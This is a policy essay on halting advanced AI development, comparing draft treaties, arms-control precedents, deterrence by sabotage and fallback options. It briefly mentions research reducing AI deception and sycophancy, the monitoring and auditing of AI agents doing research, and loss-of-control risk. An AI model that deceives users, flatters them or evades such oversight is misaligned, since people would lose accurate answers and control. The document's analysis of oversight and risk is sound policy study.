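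Two studies from August 2026 give some early evidence. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen Yueh-Han and colleagues had AI agents at Anthropic work on ten measurable faults, including deception and telling users what they want to hear. The agents reduced all ten in small open models, and their best methods beat ideas from 28 experienced researchers. This supports both sides of the debate over a halt, because it shows that AI can speed up safety research and that at least some of that research doesn't need stronger models.

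For now, aligning superintelligence mostly requires that kind of judgement. Billions of AIs doing research would produce more proposals than people could read, so the plan in *AI 2040* depends on AIs becoming good judges of research. A government shouldn't assume that AIs will develop this ability at the same time as their other abilities.

### Have the models of 2026 overtaken the plans?

MIRI wanted the halt to begin before AI could do a substantial part of AI research, because after that point governments would have to control inference as well as training.

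In 2025, Scher and colleagues cited independent experts whose median estimates for when AI would automate AI research ranged from 2028 to 2033. But some large technology companies were already saying that AI wrote a substantial fraction of their code. AI now does a growing share of the research at the leading laboratories, and by late 2026 it could probably do a substantial part, but not all of it.

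So a halt that began today would start later than MIRI intended, and limits on training wouldn't be enough. One unmonitored cluster of 16 H100s could run about 5,000 small experiments a year, each using 10²⁰ FLOP and taking less than two hours. People couldn't easily design and analyse that many, but AI agents might be able to. The ban on large runs would still slow progress a lot, because many ideas that work in small experiments fail in large ones.

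Governments could require companies at large sites to block AI research and let auditors check samples of their models' work. The chip controls in Keep The Future Human could also license inference in small amounts or limit a model's speed. A speed limit wouldn't distinguish AI research from ordinary programming, but it would reduce how much of either a hidden team of agents could do. If these checks failed, governments could withdraw the models that were best at AI research and leave weaker ones in service.

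Downloadable models are harder to control because people could run them on unmonitored hardware. Governments would probably have to accept some unmonitored use and concentrate on sites where thousands of agents could work together.

Checking inference would also reduce people's privacy. A critic of the AI Futures Project's plan points out that inspectors would be physically able to read almost everything people ask AI. The plan caps private inference, which leaves no stored records, at 100,000 H100-equivalents worldwide, and caps inference without that protection at a million times that amount. One of the plan's creators replied that it would still work reasonably well with a much larger private share. A halt that required inspectors to find AI research in ordinary conversations would have less room to increase that share. Automated filters that show inspectors only suspicious cases would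 help, if both governments could trust the filters.

### Who would decide that the halt could end?

Scher and colleagues suggest that the halt could end once alignment researchers had been solving problems for years and agreed on methods that would work for superintelligence. They also want strong controls against misuse and a monitored international project to build superintelligence. Leaders could add conditions, such as a plan to deal with mass unemployment.

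The draft names no independent judge of when the halt should end. The technical body could raise the training limits unless the United States or China objected, but ending the ban itself would take an amendment that both approved. Either government could therefore prolong the halt, even if every alignment researcher thought it should end. The two governments might also agree to end it too early. Scher and colleagues expect that leaders might someday have to weigh the danger of building superintelligence against the danger that a secret project would build it first.

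Aguirre's test, a guarantee of safety, is stricter than expert agreement, and ControlAI doesn't plan to lift the ban at all. Under *AI 2040*, once people had handed some powers to aligned AIs, Alexander would let those AIs advise on when to build superintelligence, even if they said to wait until 2100. This is sensible if the AIs really are aligned, but people would first have to establish that without relying on the AIs' own claims.

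The AI Futures Project's plan is also vague about how governments would settle disagreements. In its scenario, a Chinese company finds a way for AI to keep learning on the job, and American regulators want to ban it. The two presidents argue and threaten each other until they agree on a ban. The plan's critic objects that countries would hesitate to sign an agreement with no better procedure. The plan's creator replied that even this would improve on the present situation, and invited better ideas.

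All of these tests share the problem that any record of success would come from systems weaker than superintelligence. A partial solution is to require researchers to predict exactly what a slightly larger model would do, then train that one model under joint supervision and compare its behaviour with the predictions. If the predictions failed, the halt would continue. Repeated success would not prove that superintelligence was safe, but it would be much better evidence than a vote among experts. Negotiators should agree on the test and the judges before the halt begins, while neither government knows which of them would benefit from ending it early.

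## What do arms control treaties show about moving from a moratorium to a treaty?

In several cases, governments stopped a dangerous activity first and agreed on lasting rules later. ControlAI and Aguirre propose the same order for AI. In the four cases below, five to fourteen years passed before a treaty took effect. MIRI cites older treaties to support nearly every article of its draft. But Scher and colleagues point out that precedent shows that a plan "can be effectuated, not that it will be effective".

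### The nuclear test moratorium

Between 1953 and 1958 the United States, the Soviet Union and Britain set off 231 nuclear explosions in the atmosphere. The fallout frightened people around the world, especially after an American test in 1954 contaminated the crew of a Japanese fishing boat. In March 1958 the Soviet Union announced that it would stop testing, which put the United States under great pressure to do the same.

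*The Making of the Limited Test Ban Treaty, 1958-1963* (Burr and Montford, 2003) describes how President Eisenhower first wanted scientists from both sides to work out whether they could detect cheating. The scientists concluded that 170 monitoring posts could detect explosions in the air down to one kiloton and 90% of underground explosions down to five kilotons. The day after they finished, Eisenhower offered to stop testing for a year, and treaty talks began on 31 October.

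The moratorium lasted 34 months, but the talks stalled over inspections. American officials wanted to visit the sites of about twenty suspicious tremors a year, and the Soviets would usually accept three. Kennedy was later willing to consider six or even five, and Khrushchev suggested two or three, but they never agreed on a number. New data had made the Americans more cautious by suggesting, wrongly, that underground tests were much harder to detect than scientists had thought.

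American military chiefs argued that the moratorium was delaying new weapons and endangering the country, according to the Office of the Historian's *Summary of Print Volume VII*. Khrushchev's generals were also pressing him to resume testing. He did so on 1 September 1961, during a crisis over Berlin, and the two countries tested more than 200 weapons by the end of 1962.

Kennedy and the British prime minister, Harold Macmillan, responded by proposing a ban on tests in the atmosphere, which would need no inspectors. The Soviet Union said it would accept only a complete ban, according to the Arms Control Association's *Limited Test Ban Treaty Turns 50*. It dropped that demand after the Cuban missile crisis, and in the summer of 1963 negotiators took less than a month to agree on a ban covering the atmosphere, space and the oceans. They were able to agree because they left out underground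 tests, the only kind they couldn't verify.

The Partial Test Ban greatly reduced fallout, although France and China kept testing in the atmosphere. It did much less to slow the superpowers, who moved their tests underground. The historian Richard Rhodes, quoted by the Nuclear Museum, thinks it did little to limit their arms race but helped slow the spread of nuclear weapons by making tests more expensive. A cap on AI training could have a similar weakness, since companies could shift their effort to inference.

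### Biological weapons

On 25 November 1969, President Nixon announced that the United States would give up biological weapons and destroy its stocks. The country had a working arsenal, including anthrax. *President Nixon's Decision to Renounce the U.S. Offensive Biological Weapons Program* (Tucker and Mahan, 2009) notes that the army had to replace its agents every year because they deteriorated in storage. A six-month government review had found that the weapons offered no compelling military advantage, so the United States lost little by giving them up. Countries signed the Biological Weapons Convention in April 1972, and it took effect in March 1975.

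The convention had no inspections. The Soviet government decided to build a large programme using new genetic techniques at about the time Nixon ended the American one (Zilinskas 2016, *The Soviet Biological Weapons Program and Its Legacy in Today's Russia*). The Soviet programme violated the convention for nearly two decades. It had five military sites and nearly 50 other institutes and factories, which pretended to do civilian work (*Bioweapons from Russia*, Issues in Science and Technology). In 1979 anthrax leaked from a military site in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people, and Soviet officials blamed the deaths on bad meat. Western governments learned the programme's full size only when senior scientists defected in 1989 and 1992.

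One of those scientists, Ken Alibek, later wrote that he and his colleagues hadn't believed Nixon's announcement. The United States had stopped, but Soviet scientists couldn't check and assumed it was cheating. This is a serious problem for any plan that relies on one country's restraint to reassure another. Governments later spent about a decade trying to add verification to the convention, until the United States rejected the draft in 2001, according to the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation.

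### The limit on underground tests

In 1974 the Soviet Union was pressing for a complete ban on nuclear tests, which the United States resisted, so in March their foreign ministers agreed to seek a limit on the size of underground tests instead. An Indian nuclear test in May made this more urgent. In *The Threshold Test Ban Treaty*, Ifft recalls flying to Moscow as deputy head of an American delegation that expected to stay a few days. The talks took five weeks and produced a complete treaty, which limited tests to 150 kilotons, ten times the size of the Hiroshima bomb. Ifft credits this result to clear goals from political leaders and to scientists who were free to argue at a blackboard during formal meetings.

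The two governments didn't ratify the treaty, but in 1976 each promised to respect the limit in the meantime. They had agreed to wait until ratification to exchange the data needed to check compliance, such as the type of rock at each test site. Without that data, scientists couldn't tell whether a tremor came from an explosion slightly above the limit or slightly below it, so when critics accused the Soviets of cheating, scientists couldn't prove them wrong. For years, American analysts overestimated the size of Soviet tests because they didn't allow enough for the hard rock at the Soviet site, which absorbed less of the blast than the softer rock in Nevada.

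The deadlock ended after the two sides tried out the verification together. In December 1987 they agreed to a joint experiment, and in August and September 1988 each measured an explosion at the other's test site. They put a cable in a hole near the bomb and worked out the size of the explosion from how fast the shock wave crushed the cable. The treaty took effect on 11 December 1990, with stronger verification rules.

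The experiment took nine months to arrange and carry out, after more than a decade of accusations. The United States and China could try something similar now, without a treaty or a halt, by letting each other's engineers monitor one declared training run. They would find faults in the monitoring equipment before their security depended on it.

### CFCs and the Montreal Protocol

In 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland warned that CFCs, gases used in spray cans and refrigerators, could destroy the ozone layer. The United States banned most CFC sprays in 1978, and Sweden, Norway and Canada followed over the next few years. World consumption fell for a while, then rose again as manufacturers used more CFCs in refrigeration, foam and electronics.

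In 1985 British scientists reported a hole in the ozone layer over Antarctica. Two years later, governments signed the Montreal Protocol, which took effect in January 1989. At first it required industrial countries to halve their consumption of CFCs by the end of the 1990s, and later amendments required a complete phase-out.

The national bans reduced world consumption only briefly, but they helped bring about a treaty. American producers already faced restrictions at home and feared more, so by 1986 they preferred international limits that would also bind their foreign competitors. DuPont, the largest producer, expected to be able to sell substitutes. An AI company under a national cap would have a similar reason to support a treaty, though lobbying against the cap might be easier.

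The protocol could take effect only once at least eleven countries with two-thirds of the world's CFC consumption had joined. It also used trade limits to press other countries to join. From 1990 members could no longer import CFCs from non-members, and they later stopped exporting CFCs to them and restricted trade with them in products containing CFCs. These limits weren't enough to bring in China and India, which joined only after richer countries had agreed in 1990 to help pay for the switch to other chemicals.

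Similar trade limits might put more pressure on countries outside an AI agreement, because many countries could make CFCs but very few can make advanced AI chips. Verification would be much harder than it is for CFCs, because a secret training run releases nothing that scientists elsewhere could measure. Countries report their own CFC figures, but the gases end up in the atmosphere, where anyone with the right instruments can measure them. In 2018 scientists reported an unexpected rise in emissions of one CFC. Researchers traced much of it to eastern China, and emissions fell after the authorities there cracked down.

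### How long each case took

| What governments restrained | Restraint began | Binding treaty took effect | Years between | Years from restraint to working verification |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear tests outside the ground | 1958 | 1963 | 5 | None, since American aircraft had detected the first Soviet bomb in 1949 |
| Biological weapons | 1969 | 1975 | 5 | Still none after 57 years |
| Underground tests above 150 kilotons | 1976 | 1990 | 14 | 12, counting to the joint experiment |
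| CFCs | 1978 | 1989 | 11 | None for the world total, but about 40 to trace a large hidden source |

The AI plans allow much less time. MIRI estimates that even a joint American and Chinese pause would gain only a couple of years. If the United States stopped its companies in December 2026 and a treaty took five years, the treaty would take effect in December 2031, three years after Kokotajlo's median date for fully automated AI research. Only ControlAI's twenty years would be long enough for all four treaties, if national limits held that long.

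Most of the delay over the two test treaties came from arguments about inspections and from domestic politics. Negotiators finished both treaties in weeks once their leaders wanted a deal, though If Anyone Builds It notes that the START nuclear treaty took nine years of intermittent talks. Governments could save years on an AI agreement by developing verification before they negotiate, and by starting inspections when they sign instead of waiting for ratification.

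Governments could also begin by restricting only what they can already detect. That favours a high training cap like Aguirre's over MIRI's lower one. But a high cap, like the Partial Test Ban, would leave a lot of dangerous work legal.

### How such agreements end

In 1987 the United States and the Soviet Union signed the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty, which had no end date. It banned their ground-launched missiles with ranges between 500 and 5,500 kilometres, and they destroyed nearly 2,700 of them under inspection. The inspections ended in 2001. In 2014 the United States publicly accused Russia of testing a forbidden missile, which Russia denied, and in 2019 the United States withdrew. American officials also disliked that China could build as many of these missiles as it wanted. Russia said in 2025 that it would no longer observe the treaty's limits either.

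The withdrawal came five years after the accusation. A dispute that long over a secret AI project would probably last longer than any time gained by a joint pause.

New START shows that a treaty can give way to an informal moratorium. It was a fixed-term treaty, with inspections, that limited American and Russian long-range nuclear weapons. Russia suspended its participation in 2023, and in September 2025 President Putin offered to respect the limits informally for a year after the treaty expired. *New START Expires As U.S. Urges ‘Modernized’ Treaty* (Liang, 2026) reports that Trump called this a "good idea" but never formally replied. The treaty expired on 5 February 2026, leaving strategic nuclear weapons without a treaty limit for the first time since 1972, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *The Aftermath*. Russia said it would stay within the old limits as long as the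 United States did.

The United States wants China in the next nuclear arms treaty. China refuses to join talks for now and says the two countries with the largest arsenals must make cuts first. A freeze on AI would raise the same difficulty, since China is behind in AI too.

On 19 November 2026 Trump, Xi and Putin met in Shenzhen and promised a dialogue on nuclear risks, but they set no timetable and announced no arms control talks, according to The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit* (2026). The Arms Control Association's *A New Start, or More False Promises on Nuclear Disarmament?* (2026) calls the result useful but "woefully insufficient", because the five main nuclear powers have held such a dialogue since 2010 without tangible results on arms control. This is a bad sign for an AI treaty, because the nuclear powers have made little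 progress even though nobody doubts that nuclear weapons are dangerous, and Washington and Moscow have decades of experience in counting them.

### Where the comparison breaks down

Eisenhower could halt nuclear tests and Nixon could end the biological weapons programme by order because the government ran both. Private companies develop most advanced AI, and an American president has no clear power to stop them. The phase-out of CFCs is a closer match, since private companies made those too. But those companies could sell other chemicals for the same purposes, whereas no legal product would be worth as much to an AI company as a superintelligence it could control.

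The negotiators of 1974 also faced a dual-use problem. The Soviet Union used nuclear explosions to put out oil-well fires and wanted to dig a canal with them, but any such explosion could also teach it something about weapons. The negotiators solved this by classifying explosions by location, whatever their purpose. Any explosion at a declared weapons site counted as a weapons test, and any explosion elsewhere counted as peaceful. A companion treaty limited each peaceful explosion to 150 kilotons, the same limit as for weapons tests. MIRI's training limits also mostly ignore what a developer intends. One difference is that both superpowers soon lost interest in large peaceful explosions, while more than a billion people use AI.

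A fixed limit on computation for AI would become less effective as technology improved. The 150-kiloton limit on nuclear tests meant the same thing in 1990 as in 1976, but if the computation needed for a given AI capability kept falling threefold a year, it would fall almost five-million-fold in fourteen years. The Biological Weapons Convention avoids this problem by banning weapons according to their purpose, so it also covers germs that scientists couldn't yet engineer when it was written. However, purpose is much harder for inspectors to verify than the size of an explosion.

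The danger of superintelligence has not been demonstrated, whereas atomic bombs had destroyed two cities before anyone negotiated a test ban, and scientists could measure fallout in food. The CFC case is more encouraging, because governments banned CFC spray cans seven years before anyone reported the ozone hole. But chemists could explain how the damage would happen, and other sprays were cheap. *If Anyone Builds It* cites an international ban on blinding laser weapons as a precedent for stopping a dangerous technology early. That ban required much less of governments than a ban on superintelligence would, since few armies needed such lasers and the ban didn't have to prevent anyone from building one by accident.

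The older agreements could also survive some failures. Four countries outside the Non-Proliferation Treaty have nuclear weapons, and the treaty is still in force. The 1974 negotiators agreed that one or two slight, accidental breaches a year wouldn't count as violations. When diplomacy failed, governments sometimes had time to try force, as in the strikes on Iraqi and Iranian sites. If MIRI is right about superintelligence, a single successful violation could have permanent consequences, so an AI treaty that worked only as well as the Non-Proliferation Treaty would still fail.

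## Would deterrence work better than a negotiated halt?

Some strategists would threaten AI projects with the kind of sabotage and air strikes that governments have used against nuclear programmes, without waiting for a treaty. *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) calls this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM). Under MAIM, a state that tries to dominate the world through AI should expect its rivals to wreck the project before it is finished.

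### How the threat would work

Suppose the United States were close to superintelligence. If it kept control of the system, it could dominate China. If it lost control, China would suffer along with everyone else. China would have a reason to stop the project in either case, and the United States would have the same reason to stop a Chinese one. Hendrycks and colleagues describe a ladder of actions, each more serious than the last:

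1. Spies read a developer's messages and learn what to target.
2. Hackers or insiders steal model weights, quietly spoil a training run or make chips fail more often.
3. Attackers openly delete code, or shut down a data centre's cooling or power.
4. Missiles hit data centres or the power plants that supply them.
5. The state attacks many data centres at once, or threatens targets that have nothing to do with AI.

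Some advocates of deterrence think missiles would probably be unnecessary. Training runs often go wrong for ordinary reasons, so a developer might not realise that someone had sabotaged one. Burying a data centre would protect it from missiles, but hackers and insiders could still get in. Construction would also take three to five times as long, and the whole project could cost several hundred billion dollars.

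Hendrycks and colleagues believe MAIM already describes the situation between the great powers because AI projects are so vulnerable to sabotage. It needs no lengthy treaty talks, since governments only have to recognise their position. Hendrycks and colleagues expect a moratorium to fail because armed forces want the abilities, such as hacking, that would trigger it. Without reliable verification or a threat of force, each side would assume the other was continuing in secret.

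To keep the threat stable, governments would also have to explain the escalation ladder to each other, build data centres far from cities, allow some inspections and agree not to fortify their AI projects. The model for that last promise is the 1972 Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty, which limited missile defences so that both superpowers stayed vulnerable. The treaty is an awkward model for a strategy meant to avoid lengthy treaties, and the United States withdrew from it in 2002.

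MAIM also differs from nuclear deterrence, in which a country threatens to retaliate if attacked. Under MAIM, the country attacks first, to prevent something that hasn't happened yet. Hendrycks and Khoja (2025) accept this difference in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* and compare MAIM to American efforts to stop Iran's nuclear programme.

### What has to go right

Deterrence works only if rivals can detect a dangerous project in time, agree on what counts as dangerous, can disable the project, and can do so without starting a war. Critics have challenged all four assumptions.

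Foreign intelligence agencies can find large data centres fairly easily, but better algorithms are much harder to see. AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025) gives the example of DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model that surprised senior American officials in January 2025. Officials might also see China stockpiling chips for a national cloud service and wrongly conclude that it was about to build superintelligence.

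Hendrycks and Khoja reply that most projections put months or years between fully automated AI research and superintelligence, which leaves time to act. But if automated research made progress ten times faster, as Hendrycks and colleagues suggest it might, a project would make two and a half years' worth of progress in the three months a rival might take to notice. Inspections would help, but MIRI's *Refining MAIM* (2025) points out that the plan for getting them is circular. States are supposed to win inspections by threatening sabotage, but they can't credibly threaten to punish something they need inspections to detect.

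The main red line in MAIM is an "intelligence recursion", in which a large fleet of AIs does AI research with no people involved. Wildeford and Delaney, in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*, object that a country could approach any such line in small steps, none of which would seem to justify an attack. Hendrycks and Khoja answer that a vague line can still deter. Nobody knows exactly how bad a cyberattack on the American power grid would have to be to bring a nuclear response, and no rival seems willing to test the threshold. But an intelligence recursion would be harder to detect than a blackout, because outsiders can't measure how much of a laboratory's research AI is doing. Neither the US nor China has said at what point it would act.

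Sabotage may not stop a project for long. MIRI notes that developers can restore a copy of the model saved before the damage. Even Stuxnet, the cyberweapon that the United States and Israel reportedly used against Iran's uranium centrifuges, probably affected only about 11% of those it could have reached. In tabletop exercises, players acting as the American and Chinese governments often sabotaged each other, and both continued more slowly. RAND researcher Mazarr adds in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence* that neither country could hit hundreds of AI sites in the other's homeland without using nuclear weapons.

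Hendrycks and Khoja say that sabotage doesn't have to stop a project to be useful. A country that must guard against it has less to spend on research, and one that fortifies its sites despite repeated warnings shows hostile intent. They also point out that powerful states could block the supply of advanced chips for months or years. These are fair points, but they support MAIM only as a way to slow superintelligence down. Anyone who thinks the world needs decades to prepare would want more.

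The risk of war is the most serious problem. Wildeford and Delaney note that in 2018 the United States said it might respond to a severe enough cyberattack with nuclear weapons, so even cyberattacks, the third step on the ladder, could be extremely dangerous. Mazarr and two RAND colleagues warned of a "hair-trigger balance of AI terror", in which each side watches the other obsessively, misreads what it sees, and might strike first because it expects an attack.

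Hendrycks and Khoja reply that these dangers come from racing to build superintelligence, and that an agreed ladder reduces them. This reply is good against people who would rather race but poor against supporters of a halt, because a halt that held would also end the race.

Even a small yearly chance of error adds up over time. If each of the two countries had a 2% chance per year of mistakenly attacking a harmless project, the chance of at least one such attack would be about 33% over ten years and 70% over thirty. This risk is a good reason not to let the standoff last for decades, and Hendrycks and colleagues don't intend it to.

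Delaney, in *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, estimates how likely MAIM is to happen at all, with the United States in the lead and China as the saboteur:

- There is a 70% chance that China expects to lose nearly all its power if the United States alone gets superintelligence.
- If so, there is a 60% chance that Chinese attacks delay the American project by at least six months.
- If they do, there is a 60% chance that the United States backs down rather than risk a world war.

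Multiplying these probabilities gives about 25%. They are one analyst's guesses, and the result depends heavily on them. 80% at each step would give 51%, and 50% would give 13%. The first figure may be too high, because Delaney also notes that many influential people in China doubt that today's methods will lead to superintelligence.

### Force inside the treaty

The MIRI agreement also relies on threats. Article XII lets any member take "protective actions" if it has credible evidence that someone is building superintelligence in breach of the rules, or is about to. The target can be a member, a country that never joined or a private group. The actions include launching cyberattacks, seizing chips and, as a last resort, bombing the hardware.

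Scher and colleagues attach conditions to such action. Except in an emergency, a member must first try other measures, such as sanctions, visa bans or an appeal to the UN Security Council. The action must be necessary and proportionate, spare civilians where practical, and end when the threat does. It can't be a pretext for taking territory or overthrowing a government. As soon as security allows, the member must publish what it is attacking and what would make it stop. Other members promise not to retaliate, and the Executive Council reviews the action.

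Because that review comes after the attack, the United States could bomb a Chinese data centre without asking anyone, even though the coalition would need China's consent to inspect it. The United States could then veto a finding that its strike was unjustified. Except in emergencies, it would be better to allow force only after the target had refused an inspection.

The draft cites several precedents. Stuxnet destroyed many Iranian centrifuges in 2010. In June 2025 Israel bombed many of Iran's nuclear sites, and the United States joined in nine days later, partly to disable the enrichment plant at Fordow. Iraq obstructed UN weapons inspectors in the 1990s, which eventually led the United States and Britain to bomb it in 1998 in Operation Desert Fox. Scher and colleagues also mention the UN sanctions on Iran, most of which ended after it accepted limits on its nuclear programme in 2015.

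These cases show that states will use force to stop a weapons programme, but the results are less encouraging. Stuxnet did not end Iran's enrichment programme, and its plants were bombed fifteen years later. In 2003 the United States invaded Iraq over weapons of mass destruction that did not exist, the kind of false alarm that critics of MAIM fear. The targets also had no nuclear weapons. Hendrycks and colleagues mention a closer parallel: in the early 1960s the United States seriously considered crippling China's nuclear programme. It held back, and China tested a bomb in 1964.

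Mazarr calls MAIM a threat of preventive war, and the same objection applies to Article XII. The draft appeals to the right of self-defence in Article 51 of the UN Charter, but that right applies "if an armed attack occurs", and even a dangerous training run isn't an armed attack. Members could agree not to object if other members bomb them, but they couldn't sign away the rights of a country that had refused to join, so for that country Article XII would only be a warning that the coalition might attack.

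Scher and colleagues reply that no agreement can stop a state from defending itself, and that stating the threat openly makes it more effective and lets negotiators put limits on it. Written limits are probably better than none, but the article would also make an attack easier to justify legally, even for a government that wanted to bomb a rival for other reasons.

### Where the two approaches meet

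Supporters of a halt have accepted the need for force from the start. In his 2023 *TIME* article calling for a moratorium, Yudkowsky wrote that the countries signing it should "be willing to destroy a rogue datacenter by airstrike". Hendrycks and Khoja see deterrence as a path to agreements, because a wary government won't accept a halt unless someone can detect and stop cheating. A more developed form of MAIM would include inspections and off switches that several countries control together.

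The two sides mainly disagree about what should trigger the threat, and whether the threat should come before or after an agreement. MIRI would move the red line back from automated research to chip factories or large concentrations of chips, which outsiders can monitor much more easily. The world would wait longer for some of AI's benefits, but a state could act years before a rival got close to superintelligence. This version of deterrence seems more workable, because a government can confirm that an unregistered cluster exists but may never be sure that a laboratory has stopped needing its human researchers.

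### Giving everyone an off switch

Supporters of multi-sovereign deterrence would spread the power to intervene much more widely. An international organisation would gather most of the chips used for advanced AI into a few monitored sites, far from cities, and develop AI there for all its members. If a member broke the rules, the organisation could cut off its access first to the best models, then to all advanced models, and finally to computing power.

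Members could also shut down a site remotely if enough of them agreed. The supporters suggest around 30%, which would be any six countries in an organisation of twenty. If the organisation itself became dangerous, any country with suitable missiles could still destroy its data centres.

An off switch for chips is far less destructive than a missile, and people can usually turn the chips back on. But six countries could also use it to win a trade dispute. The United States and China would have to give an organisation control of most of their best chips, which other countries could then switch off.

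To persuade them, the supporters want countries such as France and Britain to announce in advance, in deliberately vague terms, what kinds of AI development might make them intervene. Intervention could go as far as missile strikes on data centres, including American ones. Even the supporters are unsure that this would do more good than harm. The threat would also be hard to believe, especially from Britain, whose nuclear missiles are American-made.

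### Comparing the strategies

Mazarr proposes a "Resilient Equilibrium" in which the United States and China would formally renounce strikes on each other's AI, watch each other closely and try not to fall far behind. They would also hide, disperse and fortify their AI systems so that an attack would achieve little. In *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, Frelinger and Mueller (2026) similarly want to deter conflict by making the AI industry harder to disrupt.

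| Strategy | What would keep it stable | Time it could buy | Main risk of accident | What follows success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MAIM | Each side's AI stays visible and easy to wreck | Months, or perhaps some years | An attack on a harmless project | Both powers advance together, still under threat |
| MIRI agreement | Inspections, with force in reserve | Decades, if it holds | A strike based on bad evidence | Superintelligence, once people know how to build it safely |
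| Multi-sovereign deterrence | Many countries can switch off any site | As long as enough members want a pause | Members shut down harmless work | Members share AI from a common organisation |
| Resilient Equilibrium | Attacks achieve too little to be worthwhile | Little or none | Loss of control, because development continues | Societies adapt as AI improves |

Mazarr's approach carries the least risk of war, but it depends on superintelligence arriving gradually and unevenly, without one country suddenly pulling far ahead. If that assumption is wrong, nothing in the approach would stop the race. The approach would also make a later halt harder, because inspectors would have to find chips that governments had hidden.

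MAIM's great advantage is that a government can start alone and in secret, using spies and hackers it already employs. But some preparations could damage a treaty. Delaney suggests that people who favour MAIM should oppose the highest level of security at AI laboratories, so that rivals can see inside and cyberattacks work better. That weaker security would also make American models easier to steal during a pause.

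A negotiated halt looks clearly better than deterrence for a delay of decades, because inspections give a worried government an alternative to attacking. The threat of sabotage might be the only restraint available for the next year or two, before inspections are ready. That threat would probably weaken over time, because projects that needed fewer chips and used smaller, more scattered sites would be harder for rivals to disable.

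## What happens if negotiations stall?

If the United States and China can't agree on a halt, governments have several weaker options. They could pause at home and resume if no other country followed, build the means to stop AI without using them yet, or sign a treaty that requires a pause only when tests find danger. They could also rely on companies to slow down, or wait for a crisis and then quickly make a crude deal. The entries below are rough judgements.

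| Fallback | What it achieves without China | How long it could last | Effect on a later halt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reversible pause | Stops the largest American training runs | Around a year, until Chinese models catch up | Easier if others follow, harder if it ends in a new race |
| Off Switch | The US can stop its own companies quickly | As long as governments maintain it | Much easier |
| MIRI's early stages | Chip counts and verification research at home | Years, though the records need updating | Easier, unless leaders treat them as enough |
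| Conditional treaty | Audits in the countries that join | As long as members trust the auditors | Easier, since a procedure for pausing exists |
| Waiting periods for new models | A delay of days or months per model | Until a company or legislature drops them | Slightly easier |
| Limits on capability | Slows the companies that agree | Until developers satisfy the safety conditions, or a rival ignores the limit | Easier if the measure is sound |
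| Emergency deal | Very little, since China is the other party | Months, unless something stronger replaces it | Easier if both sides keep to it |

### A pause that can be undone

*Keep the Future Human* proposes an American pause that may end if other countries don't take similar steps. The United States would thereby threaten to resume if others race, and implicitly promise to stay paused if they stop.

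A government's threat to resume racing if talks stall is easier to believe than its promise to stay stopped if its rival does. In the earlier two-player example, racing is always the better reply to a rival that races, but at a 10% risk of losing control it is also the better reply to a rival that has stopped. A Chinese official who thought Washington put the risk at 10% would expect it to find an excuse to resume. The clause therefore strengthens a government's offer if that government is visibly frightened, and otherwise weakens it.

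An American company that wanted to resume could easily find an excuse, because the clause has no deadline and doesn't define compliance. It could point to any country with an unregulated data centre. A better clause would name the countries that have to act, set a deadline and specify the evidence required. It could also raise the American cap in steps instead of removing it. If a Chinese company trained a model with 3 × 10²⁷ FLOP, American companies could go up to the same figure and no further. China wouldn't gain a lead by cheating, and the two governments would still have a cap to negotiate over.

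By contrast, Aguirre's later licensing rules prohibit any model above the cap until an international agreement lifts it. If talks failed after those rules became law, the United States could no longer resume building such models without changing its own law. That would reassure Beijing more but put less pressure on it, so negotiators would have to choose between the two.

A failed pause could make the next one harder to arrange, since companies would expect it to end too. But the register of training runs and the controls on chips could stay in place.

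### Building the brakes first

In MIRI's *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, Barnett and Scher use "Off Switch" to mean the technical, legal and institutional means of stopping AI on demand. A halt would use the Off Switch, but building one doesn't commit anyone to a halt. They argue that people who disagree about whether AI needs to stop should still want humanity to be able to stop it, and that the monitoring involved would also help against terrorism.

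Much of the switch still has to be researched. Governments would need to know which chips to monitor once a halt begins, how to check the chips they know about, and what companies and officials should do in an emergency. Barnett and Scher rate the risks of loss of control, misuse and war as low if the world builds the switch and then halts. They rate the risk of a lasting bad regime, such as a global dictatorship, as medium. These ratings depend on the halt, because building the switch wouldn't prevent superintelligence by itself.

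If negotiations stall, the United States could still prepare its own part of a halt without other countries' agreement by counting chips, passing a law that authorizes a halt, and rehearsing shutdowns. Officials already have some influence over releases. Fortune (2026) reports that OpenAI had to postpone the full release of GPT-5.6 and offer it in restricted tiers because officials thought its abilities were similar to those of the Anthropic models restricted earlier. But this only limited customers' access to the model, and OpenAI could continue training the next one.

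The early stages of MIRI's later treaty plan would add contacts with foreign governments. Even if no treaty followed, chip counts would help catch smugglers, and a hotline could stop one government from mistaking another's accident for an attack.

In July 2026, employees of the leading AI companies made a very similar request in their letter "Pacing the Frontier", which asks for American support for an international effort to develop tools for deliberately pacing automated AI development. The letter warns that society may need "the option to buy time", as quoted in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace the Frontier*. The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research* notes that the letter doesn't call for a stop or a pause.

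The letter's mild wording probably attracted people who would never endorse a halt. On 28 July the list had 1,134 signatures, nearly a quarter of them anonymous (copy by GitHub user akrolsmir, *Pacing the Frontier*, 2026). By 4 August it had more than 1,300 (Office of Congressman Josh Gottheimer, *Gottheimer Supports "Pacing the Frontier" Petition, Future of Responsible AI Innovation*, 2026). The letter doesn't slow AI development by itself, and a company can support it without changing its plans. If governments did what the signatories ask, a later halt could start much sooner after leaders decided on one.

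Some preparations could work against each other. *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy* calls for faster work on verification and for diplomacy that keeps a later deal possible, but it also calls for the United States to extend its lead over China, partly for leverage. Beijing could easily take the effort to extend that lead as evidence that the diplomacy wasn't serious.

### A treaty with a trigger

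Scholefield and colleagues call their proposal a conditional treaty, but only the pause is conditional. The other duties apply from the start:

1. Government AI safety institutes set a threshold for training computation and revise it over time.
2. Developers above the threshold let public testers examine their models during development, including the models' inner workings. Accredited private auditors check the developers' security and management.
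3. If the institutes find that a model poses an unacceptable risk, the member state must make sure that its development pauses.

Cloud companies would also report how much computing their customers use. There would be no exemption for an international laboratory like MAGIC.

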